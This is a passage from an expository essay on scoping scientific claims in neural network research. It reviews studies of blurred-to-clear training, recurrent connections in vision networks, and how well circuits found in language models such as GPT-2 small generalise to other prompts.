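The face network might also have had little left to learn because its dataset was small. It saw each person's roughly 117 photographs 100 times per stage, which may be enough to memorise them. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida, 2023) provides a partial check, because its main dataset of objects was even smaller, with 40,517 training photographs in 16 categories compared with about 46,000 photographs of faces. Training from blurred to clear still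 improved robustness only slightly, so a small dataset doesn't seem to be enough to produce a large improvement.

These experiments did not test whether training on blurred images first helps with faces in particular or with any set of images that share a layout. Eyes, nose and mouth have the same arrangement in every face, whereas images of dogs vary in both breed and pose. Cars photographed from the front would be a useful test, because they share a layout but are not faces.

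### Seeing blurred objects throughout training

Yoshihara and colleagues also trained a network with half of the images in every batch blurred. It became robust to a wide range of blur, much as people are. Convolutional networks can therefore learn to recognise blurred objects, but they lose this ability if later training leaves out blurred images. A 2021 study by Avberšek and colleagues had similarly found that the benefits of training from coarse to fine detail lasted only if blurred images stayed in the training. Jang and Tong's *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (2024) also supports training on a mixture of blurred and sharp images.

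The blurred-to-clear sequence also failed in many similar settings. Yoshihara and colleagues trained each main network from eight random starts. They tried twelve combinations of training length and initial learning rate, which sets how much training adjusts the connections. The network failed to train with one combination, and none of the others made the sequence significantly more effective. The sequence also had no advantage with 1,000 categories, and results were similar with VGG16 and ResNet-50.

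Mixed training also has limits. When the researchers covered alternate tiles of an image in grey, which leaves the overall shape visible, people still recognised the images well, but the mixed-trained network did no better than one trained on sharp images. When the researchers left the blurred images of one category out of training, the network recognised 19% of blurred images in that category, compared with 78% in the others. When they did this for half of the categories, its accuracy on those categories fell to 5%, which is about chance. So a network that has learned to recognise blurred images of some categories may not recognise blurred images of others.

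If later training overwrites what the network learned from blurred images, making smaller adjustments during that training should protect it. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025) tested this in *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development* by cutting the learning rate halfway through training, when the images changed from blurred to clear. This added at most 6 percentage points with AlexNet and ImageNet, and less with a ResNet. Networks trained on only clear or only blurred images also improved somewhat, so part of the gain probably came from better training in general.

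The same experiment suggests that the sequence has some effect on objects. Of the four sequences from the 2018 study, blurred-to-clear training again gave the best results overall, although the network remained far from fully robust. This differs from Jang and Tong's result mainly in degree. Their first stage used stronger blur (σ = 8 instead of 4), which leaves less detail in common with the later clear images. Yoshihara and colleagues also found a tiny improvement with 16 categories, so the effect on objects is probably small rather than zero.

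### Accuracy on ordinary images

Early blur could help a network learn objects without making it robust to blur. In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) measured how accurately ResNet-50 learned ecoset, a dataset of more than 500 everyday categories such as dogs and trucks. They reduced the blur from σ = 5 to none over the first 50 passes and trained ten networks in each condition.

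Networks that started with blurred images became more accurate than those trained only on clear images when the images were grey, but this benefit almost disappeared when the images were in colour. Averaged over grey and colour, blur had no significant effect (p = 0.11), but the interaction between blur and colour was significant (p < 0.0001). Jinsi and colleagues suggest that a network without colour has to rely more on shape and texture, so blurring, which emphasises overall shape, makes more difference.

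The benefit remained when they trained the grey networks further on sharp ImageNet photographs, and extended to fine distinctions, such as between breeds. But it was less apparent when they used a standard method of adjusting the learning rate during training, so early blur may have made up for suboptimal training.

These results seem to contradict Jang and Tong's, but the two studies measured different things. Starting with blurred images can help a network learn categories, even if the network fails on blurred images at the end of training. Colour can't explain the difference, since Jang and Tong also used grey images. Testing the networks from both studies on clear and on blurred images would allow a proper comparison.

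### Separating acuity, contrast and colour

Besides having blurred vision, infants see little colour and need strong contrast. In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) trained AlexNet on blurred grey photographs of objects for 100 passes and then on sharp colour ones for another 100. Its shape bias (its tendency to go by shape when shape and texture conflict) was much stronger than that of a normally trained network. The result held across five random starts and several versions of the network.

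They then ablated first-layer filters. Removing fewer than a quarter of them, starting with those least sensitive to colour, eliminated the shape bias. Removing the same number of the most colour-sensitive filters had no comparable effect. Early training on degraded images can have lasting effects on a network that recognises objects. But because blur and the lack of colour always occurred together, the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

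Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, varied acuity, contrast and colour separately. They combined decades of measurements of human vision into curves running from birth to age 25, and altered the training images to match the simulated age. For acuity, they reduced the blur over time, and for colour, they moved gradually from grey to full colour. For contrast, they split each image into its spatial frequencies and deleted every component with less power than

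T_t = P_max β(1 − C_t) / max(t/λ, 1).

Here t is the simulated age in months, P_max is the power of the strongest component in the image, and C_t is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. β sets how much of the image is filtered out at simulated birth, and λ controls how quickly the threshold falls. At first the network receives only the strongest components, which mostly carry the overall structure of the scene.

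The table shows the shape bias of ResNet-50 when different aspects of vision matured during training.

| What matured during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (normal images throughout) | 34% |
| Acuity | 41% |
| Acuity and colour | 44% |
| Contrast | 73% |
| Acuity, contrast and colour | 85% |

Contrast had by far the largest effect, although most earlier work focused on blur. Contrast also contributed most to robustness against most kinds of image damage. Acuity and colour helped mainly with some kinds of blur and with compressed images.

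This may not be a fair comparison between blur and contrast. Lu and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings on a small dataset and chose among them partly by shape bias. Two of the three settings they varied, β and λ, affect only contrast, and the third sets how quickly the network ages. The strength of the blur came directly from human measurements, so they tuned contrast but not blur. They also trained only one network for each row of the table. The contrast threshold also removes some fine detail, because fine detail in photographs usually has little power.

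The amount of training on strongly blurred images may also explain why acuity and colour had a small effect here and a large one in the AlexNet experiment. Each pass represents two months of life, so the first year takes only 6 of the 150 passes. Human acuity improves most during that year, so the network was trained on strongly blurred images only briefly, whereas AlexNet received them for half of its training.

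The full training schedule generalised well across datasets and networks. Lu and colleagues chose the settings on the small dataset, then applied them without further tuning to ecoset and ImageNet, and to eight other network designs. Shape bias rose every time. ResNet-50 trained with all three aspects also recognised blurred faces and objects about as well as the people in Jang and Tong's experiment. On normal ecoset images, it was about 4 points less accurate than the standard network.

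So a developmental sequence can make a network robust to blurred objects, even though reducing blur alone did little in the earlier experiments. This may be because contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity, so the network keeps seeing degraded images for much of its training, which may prevent it from forgetting how to handle them. Following the schedule with a long period of training on normal images would test this. If the robustness disappeared, the schedule would have worked largely as mixed training does.

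The studies also found different effects of training order, but both results can be true because shape bias and robustness to blur are different measures. Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, so that the network saw the same range of degradations in random order, and found a weaker shape bias than with the natural order. Katzhendler and Weinshall found that mixing blurred and clear faces produced more robustness to blur than showing the blurred ones first.

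*Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) starts from the 2018 face result and proposes a general training method that goes from highly blurred to clear images. To show that the order makes such a method work, researchers need to compare it with training on clear images and with mixed training on the same blurred and clear images.

### Wording the claim

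The original hypothesis was about children. Based on it, the National Eye Institute, which funded the 2018 study, suggested that children who have cataract surgery may benefit from a more gradual improvement in acuity. But results from a network trained on celebrities' faces are weak evidence for changing how doctors treat infants.

Experiments on adults don't fill the gap, because adults have already learned to recognise faces. In any case, early blur did not help them. According to The Ophthalmologist's *What simulated cataracts reveal about how patients learn faces*, people who learned new faces through a simulated cataract needed three times as many blocks of training as people who learned them clearly. When they later saw the faces clearly, they did no better than the other group did when the faces were blurred.

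Jang and Tong conclude that blurred vision in infancy is unlikely to explain why adults can recognise blurred objects. They point out that people see blur throughout life, in peripheral vision and whenever an object is out of focus. This experience resembles mixed training, which did make networks robust on objects. But that result shows only that lifelong exposure could explain people's robustness.

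"Starting with blurred images makes vision robust" is therefore too broad. It doesn't distinguish networks from children, faces from objects, or robustness to blur from accuracy and shape bias. A claim that fits the main experiments would be:

Training AlexNet and VGG-19 on grey photographs, first blurred (σ = 8) and then clear, made their recognition of 395 people's faces much more robust to blur than training on clear photographs alone. The same sequence gave little or no lasting robustness on 1,000 categories of objects. In separate experiments with AlexNet, mixing blurred and clear images throughout training gave more robustness than showing the blurred ones first, for both faces and objects. We expect the sequence to give lasting robustness on other tasks that a network can nearly master from blurred images. Finding such a task where the robustness disappeared would be evidence against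 this.

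## Example: recurrent connections help on some visual tasks and not on others

Recurrent connections come in two kinds. *Horizontal connections* join units within a layer, usually ones that respond to different places in the image, and *top-down connections* run from a later layer back to an earlier one. The visual cortex has both, but most convolutional networks that researchers compare with the brain have neither. Many neuroscientists suspect that this difference explains why people can recognise partly hidden or unclear objects that these networks fail to recognise.

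The claim that recurrence explains recognition under difficult viewing covers two kinds of connection and many tasks. One experiment tested each kind of connection separately on two tasks.

### Tracing curves and separating letters

In *Disentangling Neural Mechanisms for Perceptual Grouping*, Kim, Linsley and colleagues (2019) trained networks to decide whether two white dots lie on the same object. The objects are two winding curves in a cluttered image in the Pathfinder task, and two overlapping letters in the cluttered-letters task.

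A winding curve has no characteristic overall shape, but each piece continues smoothly into the next, so one can trace it from one dot towards the other. Letters have familiar overall shapes but are hard to trace, because the strokes of one letter run into those of the other. Kim and colleagues also warped and pixelated the letters to make their local details unreliable. Neuroscientists have long associated tracing with horizontal connections, and the use of knowledge about whole objects with top-down connections.

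Each task had three levels of difficulty. For curves, the researchers lengthened the target from 6 to 9 and then 14 segments. For letters, they let the relative positions vary more and made the rotation, size and slant of one letter less dependent on those of the other. Individual letters varied by the same amount at every level, so the harder levels added only new combinations of letters.

Each task used the same number of images at every level, 60,000 for curves and 45,000 for letters, with a tenth held out for testing. In pilot tests, these were the smallest numbers with which every network passed 90% accuracy on the easy version. A network that failed at a harder level therefore couldn't learn the task from that many images, though it might still learn it from more.

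### Removing one type of connection

The full network had both types of connection and processed each image over eight time steps. The researchers compared it with versions that lacked one type or both. They trained every version from scratch, so a failure can't come from removing a part the network had learned to rely on.

| Recurrent connections | Curves | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and top-down | Solved at every level | Solved at every level |
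| Horizontal only | Solved, with little loss at harder levels | Struggled even at the easy level |
| Top-down only | Struggled as curves grew longer | Solved at every level |
| Neither | Struggled | Struggled |

Which type of connection helps depends on the task. Testing only curves would have suggested that horizontal connections do the grouping and top-down connections are unnecessary, while testing only letters would have suggested the reverse.

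The pattern held when Kim and colleagues changed the required output. They marked one object with a single dot and trained networks to pick out all its pixels, using only the hardest images. They scored the results from 0 to 1, penalising both missed pixels and wrongly included ones. The horizontal-only network scored 0.79 on curves and the top-down-only network scored 0.83 on letters, but neither reached 0.6 on the other task. Two other standard designs of recurrent unit showed the same division, with lower scores. The networks' activity also fits the proposed explanation. It spread step by step along the marked curve in networks with horizontal connections, while in those with top-down connections it rose across the whole marked letter and fell on the other letter.

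Removing the top-down connections also cut off the deeper layers, which in this design influence the answer only through those connections. The horizontal-only network may therefore have failed on letters because it lacked the features that deeper layers compute. The top-down-only network also failed on letters when it ran for a single time step, which counts against this being the whole explanation, because that network still had its deeper layers. A better control would keep the deeper layers and send their output straight to the final decision. It is also unclear why the horizontal-only network struggled with easy letters when every network had passed 90% on them in the pilot tests.

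Two variants of the task showed where the difficulty lay. In one, the letters never touched or overlapped, and in the other they overlapped but differed in brightness. All the networks, including those without top-down connections, performed well on both at every level of difficulty, so the letters themselves were not too hard for the horizontal-only network. That network failed when overlapping letters had the same brightness, which leaves no local cue to where one letter ends and the other begins. A claim that top-down connections help to separate letters should specify that the letters overlap and have the same brightness.

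### Why horizontal connections suit curves

*Towards a more general understanding of the algorithmic utility of recurrent connections* (Larsen and Druckmann, 2022) shows that repeated sideways signals can solve a related tracing task with very few parameters. Given a grid of black and white pixels, the task is to find every white pixel that connects to the edge of the image through other white pixels. One solution is to tag the white pixels at the edge, then repeatedly tag every white pixel that has a tagged neighbour until nothing changes.

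A recurrent network can do this with one unit per pixel, each receiving signals from its four neighbours:

x_i(t) = tanh(β[w Σ_j x_j(t − 1) + aI_i + b]).

Here x_i(t) is close to +1 if pixel i has a tag at step t and close to −1 if it doesn't. The sum runs over the four neighbours, and I_i is +1 for a white pixel and −1 for a black one. The number β is large, which pushes the result towards +1 or −1. Away from the border, the network gives the right answer if w, a and b satisfy three conditions:

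−2w + a + b > 0, so that a white pixel with one tagged neighbour gets a tag;

−4w + a + b < 0, so that a white pixel with no tagged neighbours doesn't;

4w − a + b < 0, so that a black pixel never does, even if all its neighbours have tags.

The values w = 1, a = 4 and b = −1 satisfy all three, since the left-hand sides come to 1, −1 and −1. The same values work for every such pixel in an image of any size. By contrast, a feedforward network that checked every possible path separately would need a number of units that grows exponentially with image size.

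The recurrent solution is slow because the tag moves only one pixel per step. Larsen and Druckmann trained many network designs on this task, with up to thirty layers, and searched for the best training settings for each. Recurrent networks were the most efficient when they could run for as long as they needed, but fast feedforward networks could do better under a tight time limit. So even on a task that suits recurrence unusually well, its advantage depends on having enough time, a condition that is easy to leave out of the claim. Networks that combined a fast feedforward route with a recurrent one did well with either little or plenty of time.

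### Feedforward networks and human answers

Kim and colleagues also tested four standard feedforward networks. ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 solved the curves at every level but failed on the harder letters. ResNet-18 and a U-Net, which shrinks the image into coarse maps and then expands them, solved the letters at every level but failed on the harder curves. Recurrence is therefore not necessary for either task, although none of these four networks solved both.

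The feedforward networks' failures also depended on the amount of data and the size of the network. With four times as many images, ResNet-50 solved the hardest letters, though ResNet-152 still didn't. Widening ResNet-18 until it had about as many parameters as ResNet-50 improved its accuracy on the hardest curves, but left it far behind ResNet-50. The full recurrent network solved both tasks with less than a tenth of the parameters of these feedforward networks. These results support a claim about learning efficiently from limited data, which is narrower than a claim about what feedforward networks can do.

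To compare the networks with people, Kim and colleagues recruited 648 participants online, half for each task. Each participant judged 90 images and had between 0.8 and 1.6 seconds per image. People did well on both tasks, and their accuracy didn't fall significantly as difficulty rose. The researchers then correlated how well people did on each of the hardest images with the output of each network that had solved the task. They divided each correlation by the highest value possible given how much people disagreed with one another.

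| Curves | Share of the ceiling | Letters | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal only | 0.72 | Horizontal and top-down | 0.63 |
| Horizontal and top-down | 0.62 | Top-down only | 0.54 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.43 | U-Net | 0.32 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.23 | ResNet-18 | 0.25 |

The recurrent networks resembled people more closely than feedforward networks that had also solved the task, and the ranking stayed the same after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. Kim and colleagues conclude that a network with every type of connection matches human strategies best. The results for letters fit that conclusion, but for curves the network with only horizontal connections matched people more closely.

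The images are synthetic, and the researchers designed each task to offer only one kind of cue. They describe the two tasks as opposite ends of a range found in nature. Most photographs fall between these extremes and offer both cues, so the experiment can't show how much either kind of connection would help with them. Each network's score is also the best of 20 training runs, with five random starts at each of four learning rates. It shows what a design can achieve when training goes well, but not how often that happens. Because the researchers used the same held-out images to choose the best run and to score it, all the scores are probably a little too high.

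### Digits and objects behind clutter

The broader claim, that recurrence explains recognition under difficult viewing, comes largely from experiments with occlusion and noise. Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained small networks to name digits in three kinds of difficult images. In the first, fragments of other digits covered a single target. In the second, up to five digits overlapped and the network had to name them all. The third had random noise over handwritten digits.

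All the networks had two convolutional layers, and the recurrent ones ran for four time steps. Two larger feedforward networks served as controls, one with bigger filters and one with more filters. The table gives the error rates, in percent, for the three recurrent networks and for the control with bigger filters, which did better than the other control.

| Test | Feedforward, bigger filters | Top-down only | Horizontal only | Both |
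|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit under 50 fragments | 29.6 | 17.0 | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| Five overlapping digits | 14.0 | 15.8 | 12.3 | 11.5 |
| Handwritten digit, strong noise | 17.4 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| Trained under 50 fragments, tested on a clear digit | 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

Recurrence usually helped, but the best kind of connection depended on the task. Horizontal connections helped more than top-down ones when the images contained fragments, but less when they contained noise. With five overlapping digits, the top-down network did worse than the feedforward control. The researchers had predicted no particular benefit from recurrence with random noise, because a fixed filter can be optimal for removing it, but all three recurrent networks made far fewer errors than the controls.

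The size of the effect depends on the choice of control. With 50 fragments, the control with more filters had an error rate of 68.5%, so recurrence seems to help much more when compared with that control than with the one with bigger filters. Spoerer and colleagues suggest that bigger filters provide some of the benefit of recurrence, since both let a unit use information from a wider area. Neither control was deeper than the original network, but the recurrent networks ran for four steps, which gave them a longer chain of computation.

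Depth was also a problem in *Beyond core object recognition* (2019). Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues showed 15 people pictures of objects for 34 milliseconds each and recorded the magnetic fields produced by their brain activity. They trained a program to tell from the recordings which object a person had seen. Its accuracy peaked 139 milliseconds after an unobstructed object appeared, and 199 milliseconds after an object that was 60% covered. In half of the trials, a meaningless pattern, called a mask, followed the picture. A mask is thought to interrupt recurrent processing while leaving the first forward sweep mostly intact. The mask impaired recognition of the covered objects and had no significant effect on recognition of the others.

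The delay and the effect of the mask are good evidence that people need extra processing for hidden objects. The comparison of networks is weaker evidence that this processing has to be recurrent. A recurrent network matched human accuracy under occlusion, while AlexNet and a purely feedforward version of the recurrent network were less accurate. But the recurrent network was equivalent to a very deep feedforward one, and the two feedforward networks were shallow. Rajaei and colleagues accept that much deeper feedforward networks might do better.

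### Every finite recurrent network has a feedforward equivalent

The problem of depth reflects a general mathematical fact. Suppose a layer receives an image x through feedforward weights U and its own previous activity through recurrent weights W, and f turns a unit's total input into its activity. Over three steps, the layer computes

h₁ = f(Ux), h₂ = f(Ux + Wh₁), h₃ = f(Ux + Wh₂).

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives

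h₃ = f(Ux + W f(Ux + W f(Ux))).

A feedforward network with three layers can compute exactly what a recurrent network computes in three steps, if every layer receives the image and all the layers use the same weights. Researchers call this unrolling the network, and it works for any finite number of steps. Accuracy tests therefore can't show that a recurrent network does something no feedforward network could do.

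Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, accept that a recurrent network can be unrolled into an equivalent feedforward one, but argue that recurrence still matters. An unrolled network needs a separate physical copy of its units and connections for every step, and a brain or a phone may have no room for them. A recurrent network reuses the same parts. It can also stop early on an easy image and continue on a hard one, whereas an ordinary feedforward network has a fixed depth. However, a deep network can be compressed into a recurrent one only if repeating the same operation is useful. This is true of some networks. In earlier work by Liao and Poggio that they cite, deep residual networks performed about as well when their layers had to share weights as when they did not.

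This reply changes the claim that researchers need to test. If recurrence matters because it saves resources, anyone who claims that a recurrent network is better than a feedforward one needs to specify which resource the two have in equal amounts. For example, Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, trained a network with horizontal connections and several feedforward controls on ordinary photographs from ImageNet and ecoset.

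Whether the recurrent network was more accurate than its feedforward counterparts depended on what the researchers matched. With equal numbers of parameters (28.9 million), the recurrent network classified 64.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly and a deeper feedforward network 62.7%. The recurrent network's advantage on ecoset was similar, at about 1.6 points. With equal amounts of computation, the advantage disappeared: no difference exceeded 0.7 points, and the only significant one favoured a feedforward network. An unrolled version with the same sequence of operations but separate weights at each step was more accurate than the recurrent network, but it had 212.7 million parameters.

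The tie depended on letting the network decide when to stop. After each step, it assigned a probability p_k to every category k, and the researchers measured its uncertainty by the entropy,

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k,

which is zero when one category has all the probability. The network stopped once H fell below a chosen threshold, so it saved computation on easy photographs and could spend more on hard ones. When it ran for the same number of steps on every photograph, it was slightly less accurate than a feedforward network that used as much computation.

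The researchers also compared the networks' stopping times with the reaction times of twenty people, who judged whether each of 96 pictures showed something animate. The feedforward networks had extra outputs partway through so that they could stop early too. The recurrent network trained on ecoset predicted human reaction times better than every feedforward network, including the unrolled one. The version trained on ImageNet was not significantly better than two of the feedforward networks, so the result depends partly on the training data. No network predicted a person's reaction times as well as the average of the other participants did.

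### Comparing recurrence with size under difficult viewing

Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, tested the broader claim on many more conditions. They altered pictures of people, cats, buses and five other kinds of object in 16 ways, such as covering parts, deleting parts, adding a cluttered background or scrambling some of the detail. The 218 people in the analysis saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, with a mask in half of the trials. The mask lowered accuracy in the eight hardest conditions but not significantly in the nine easiest, which included the unaltered pictures. By this usual test, the hard conditions required recurrent processing in people.

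The researchers then tested 15 networks, nine of them recurrent. The recurrent ones had horizontal connections, top-down connections or both, in some or all layers. They were generally more accurate than the smaller feedforward networks they were built from, but had no clear advantage over feedforward networks of similar size. Across all 15 networks, accuracy correlated with the number of parameters (r = 0.69), more strongly in the hard conditions (r = 0.75) than in the easy ones (r = 0.55). After allowing for size, the estimated difference between recurrent and feedforward networks was 1.3 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.34).

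Larger networks were also more like people in how their accuracy varied across the alterations, and the best match was VGG16, a large feedforward network. Among recurrent networks, however, the larger ones were less like people in the specific mistakes they made, such as calling a cat a bird (r = −0.84). Feedforward networks showed no such decline. People's own pattern of mistakes was only moderately reliable, with a correlation of 0.52 between two halves of the human data.

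These results are strong evidence against a general claim that adding recurrence makes networks see more as people do under difficult conditions. They don't rule out a benefit of a point or so, because the p-value implies a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way, and the advantage on ordinary photographs in 2020 was not much larger than that benefit. VGG16 may also account for much of the correlation with size. It has 110 million parameters, more than twenty times as many as the smallest network, and was about 10% more accurate than the others on average, but it also differs from most of them in design.

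Maniquet and colleagues adapted each network to the eight categories 20 times from different random starts, but all 20 versions began from the same ImageNet training. Their error bars therefore don't include variation from that first, longer stage. One family of networks also received smaller images (128 pixels across instead of 224), which could affect how well it recognised objects with hidden parts.

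A difference in training may explain much of the conflict with the digit experiments. The 2017 networks were trained on digits obscured by fragments or noise, so their recurrent connections could adapt to them. The 2025 networks were trained on ordinary photographs and on objects against plain backgrounds, and the altered pictures appeared only in the test. Recurrent connections may help with occlusion only after training on occluded objects, much as networks stayed robust to blur only when training continued to include blurred images. Training the same 15 networks on the altered pictures would test this. Maniquet and colleagues suggest training on tasks that target recurrent processing.

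### Running for longer on harder images

Another experiment suggests that whether recurrent connections help depends on how many steps the network can take. In *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained networks on small photographs with slight random noise and tested them on 15 kinds of corruption, at up to five levels of severity. Their recurrent networks could take up to 100 steps in the test, compared with the five that Maniquet and colleagues allowed. These networks were more accurate than a ResNet on most kinds of corruption, with about a sixth as many parameters. One of them reached 60% accuracy after 6 steps at the third level of severity and after 13 steps at the fifth.

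A recurrent network that took 24 steps also did better than a feedforward network of equal depth, so depth alone doesn't explain its advantage. But the networks differed in more than recurrence, because only the recurrent one received the processed image again at every step and had gates that control how much of the old activity to keep. Comparing it with an unrolled network that has the same gates and inputs but separate weights for each step would show whether reusing the weights matters.

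The experiment also exposes a weakness in the argument from flexible computing time. Running a network for too long can make its answers worse, so there has to be a way to choose when to stop it. Tran and colleagues trained their networks to judge how far an image had been rotated as well as what it showed. They rotated the images themselves, so they knew the correct answers and could find the number of steps at which the network judged rotation best, then use that number for recognition. In the procedure they describe, they choose one number for a whole test set. The number of steps therefore depends on how damaged the set is overall, and harder images within it get no extra steps.

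### Different connections with similar results

Even when recurrence clearly improves recognition, the improvement may not show how the recurrence works. Lindsay's 2023 review makes this point with *Bio-inspired neural networks implement different recurrent visual processing strategies* (2022), in which Lindsay, Mrsic-Flogel and Sahani trained a small feedforward network on clean handwritten digits and then froze its weights. They then added recurrence in four ways. Because the original weights were frozen, any change in the network's activity had to come from the new connections.

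The researchers trained two of the additions, horizontal and top-down connections, to improve the recognition of degraded digits. The third was also top-down, but it learned to predict the first layer's activity from the second layer's, using only clean digits. The fourth was a fixed horizontal filter, modelled on the brain, in which nearby units excite one another and more distant ones suppress one another. All four improved accuracy on degraded digits as the network ran for longer, whereas random recurrent connections did not.

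The researchers then checked whether recurrence made the activity for a degraded digit more like the activity for the same digit without damage. Predictive connections did this from the first layer onward. With the two trained forms, first-layer activity mostly moved further from the clean version, and only later layers moved closer to it. The trained connections spread the images further apart in the first layer, which apparently allowed the later layers to separate the digits better.

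Anatomy predicted these strategies poorly. The trained horizontal and top-down connections changed the network in similar ways and led to similar mistakes. But the trained and predictive top-down connections differed considerably inside the network and in the kinds of damage they helped with. The predictive ones improved accuracy only with pixel noise and blur, while the trained ones also helped with low contrast and hidden parts.

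Lindsay and colleagues also looked for these strategies in brain scans of five people who had viewed blurred and clear pictures. They found reasonably strong support for the predictive form in one person's scans, and no strong support for the trained forms in anyone's. This is too little evidence to settle which form the brain uses, especially because brain scans track rapid changes poorly.

These findings seem to conflict with the experiment on curves and letters, where the type of connection decided which task a network could solve, but the difference in tasks may explain this. On a small image of one digit, horizontal and top-down connections can probably each supply enough information about the rest of the image. Tracing a long curve requires passing precise local information over a distance, and separating overlapping letters requires knowledge of whole shapes. Maniquet and colleagues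 also found no alteration that favoured one type of connection, perhaps because none of their 16 isolated a single demand as sharply as the curve and letter tasks did.

The arrangement of top-down connections can matter even when it doesn't affect ordinary accuracy. *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* describes networks with four layers for images and three for sounds. In one arrangement, modelled on the human brain, feedforward signals run from the visual layers to the auditory ones and top-down signals run back. Another reverses this, and three more use randomly chosen directions.

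The researchers trained the networks to name images, some ambiguous with a helpful sound and others clear with a misleading one. They then tested the networks on ambiguous images with sounds that didn't match. The brain-like network favoured the image over the sound from the start of training, while the others learned to only later. It was also slower to learn to use helpful sounds. When the researchers trained them on clear images alone, all the networks learned equally well.

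## Example: circuits in language models tested on other prompts, tasks and models

In most of the vision studies, researchers built a mechanism into a network or trained the network in a particular way. Researchers who study language models more often take a trained model and search it for a circuit, the parts that produce a behaviour. They usually search one model with one kind of prompt, so the circuit they find may not carry over to other prompts, tasks or models.

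A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Most are transformers, whose layers each contain several *attention heads* and an *MLP block*. A head attends to earlier tokens, which means it copies information from them, giving some more weight than others. An MLP block is a small feedforward network that processes the information at each token separately. Every head and block adds its output to a running total, which later heads and blocks take as input. The model then turns the final total into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

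### How researchers find and score a circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the recipient, and the plausible wrong answer is John, the giver. They generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main score was the logit difference, the recipient's logit minus the giver's. GPT-2 small gave the recipient a higher logit than the giver in 99.3% of the sentences.

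Wang and colleagues searched backwards from the output. They replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. They then looked for the heads that influence the ones with the largest effects, and so on. The circuit they found has 26 of the model's 144 heads. They say it finds the names in the sentence, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Some heads detect that John has already occurred, some steer attention away from John, and others copy the remaining name.

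A circuit is *sufficient* if the model still performs the task when researchers disable everything else, and *necessary* if performance falls when they disable the circuit. The usual measure of sufficiency is faithfulness, which Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m is the average logit difference, G is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything else disabled, and ∅ is the model with every part disabled. A score of 1 means the circuit performs like the whole model. The score can exceed 1 or fall below 0.

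The result depends on how researchers disable a part of the model. Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt later parts that rely on its usual level of activity. Wang and colleagues instead replaced the output with the head's average output on sentences that follow the same template but contain three unrelated names. This keeps information about grammar and removes information about which name occurs twice.

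They also tested whether the circuit was complete, and it failed the hardest of these tests. One complication was a set of backup heads that copy the name only when the usual heads are disabled. The search left out the MLP blocks, so the circuit describes only what the attention heads contribute, although the model couldn't do the task when every MLP block except the first was disabled.

Researchers have since automated the search. One method, ACDC, goes through the connections between parts and discards each one whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. A faster method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate the importance of all the parts or connections at once.

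### Other prompts

If the three-step description is right, the circuit should fail when both names occur twice, because the second step would remove both. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding "Mary was happy" before the part about John's gift and, in another version, a further sentence about Mary. When both names occurred twice, GPT-2 small still ranked Mary above John about 89% of the time.

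The table gives the average logit difference on 200 prompts of each kind. Nainani and colleagues found the extended circuit later, using the new prompts.

| Times the prompt names the recipient | Whole model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the new prompts, the original circuit did better than the full model because of how the circuit was scored. In the original sentences only the giver's name occurs twice, so the circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary". Scoring disables all connections outside the circuit, which removes the signal that "Mary" also occurs twice. The circuit then suppresses only "John", which is always the wrong answer. In the full model, one of the suppressing heads attends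 about equally to the two names, but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary".

When Nainani and colleagues repeated the search on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads. Adding 10 connections for each extra mention of the recipient brought the circuit's logit difference to 77% and 79% of the model's. So the heads generalise to these prompts, but the three-step description does not, because it doesn't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. The researchers traced part of this choice to an early head that favours whichever name comes first. The new prompts are near settings, since they differ from the originals by only a sentence or two.

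*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a circuit that generalised more widely. The circuit makes verbs agree with their subjects, and it also worked with other templates, natural sentences, 13 new subjects and 36 new pairs of verb forms. It had trouble when an adverb came before the verb. Activity recorded on other templates also worked when the researchers inserted it into the simplest template, but activity from the simplest template did not work in the others. A claim about this circuit should state both limits.

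#### Circuits for different kinds of sum

Researchers can also find a separate circuit for each kind of prompt and compare them. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gave every connection e in a model M the score

c(e) = E[L(M without e) − L(M)],

which is the average change in a performance measure L when e is disabled. Two kinds of prompt have similar circuits if they rank the connections in a similar order.

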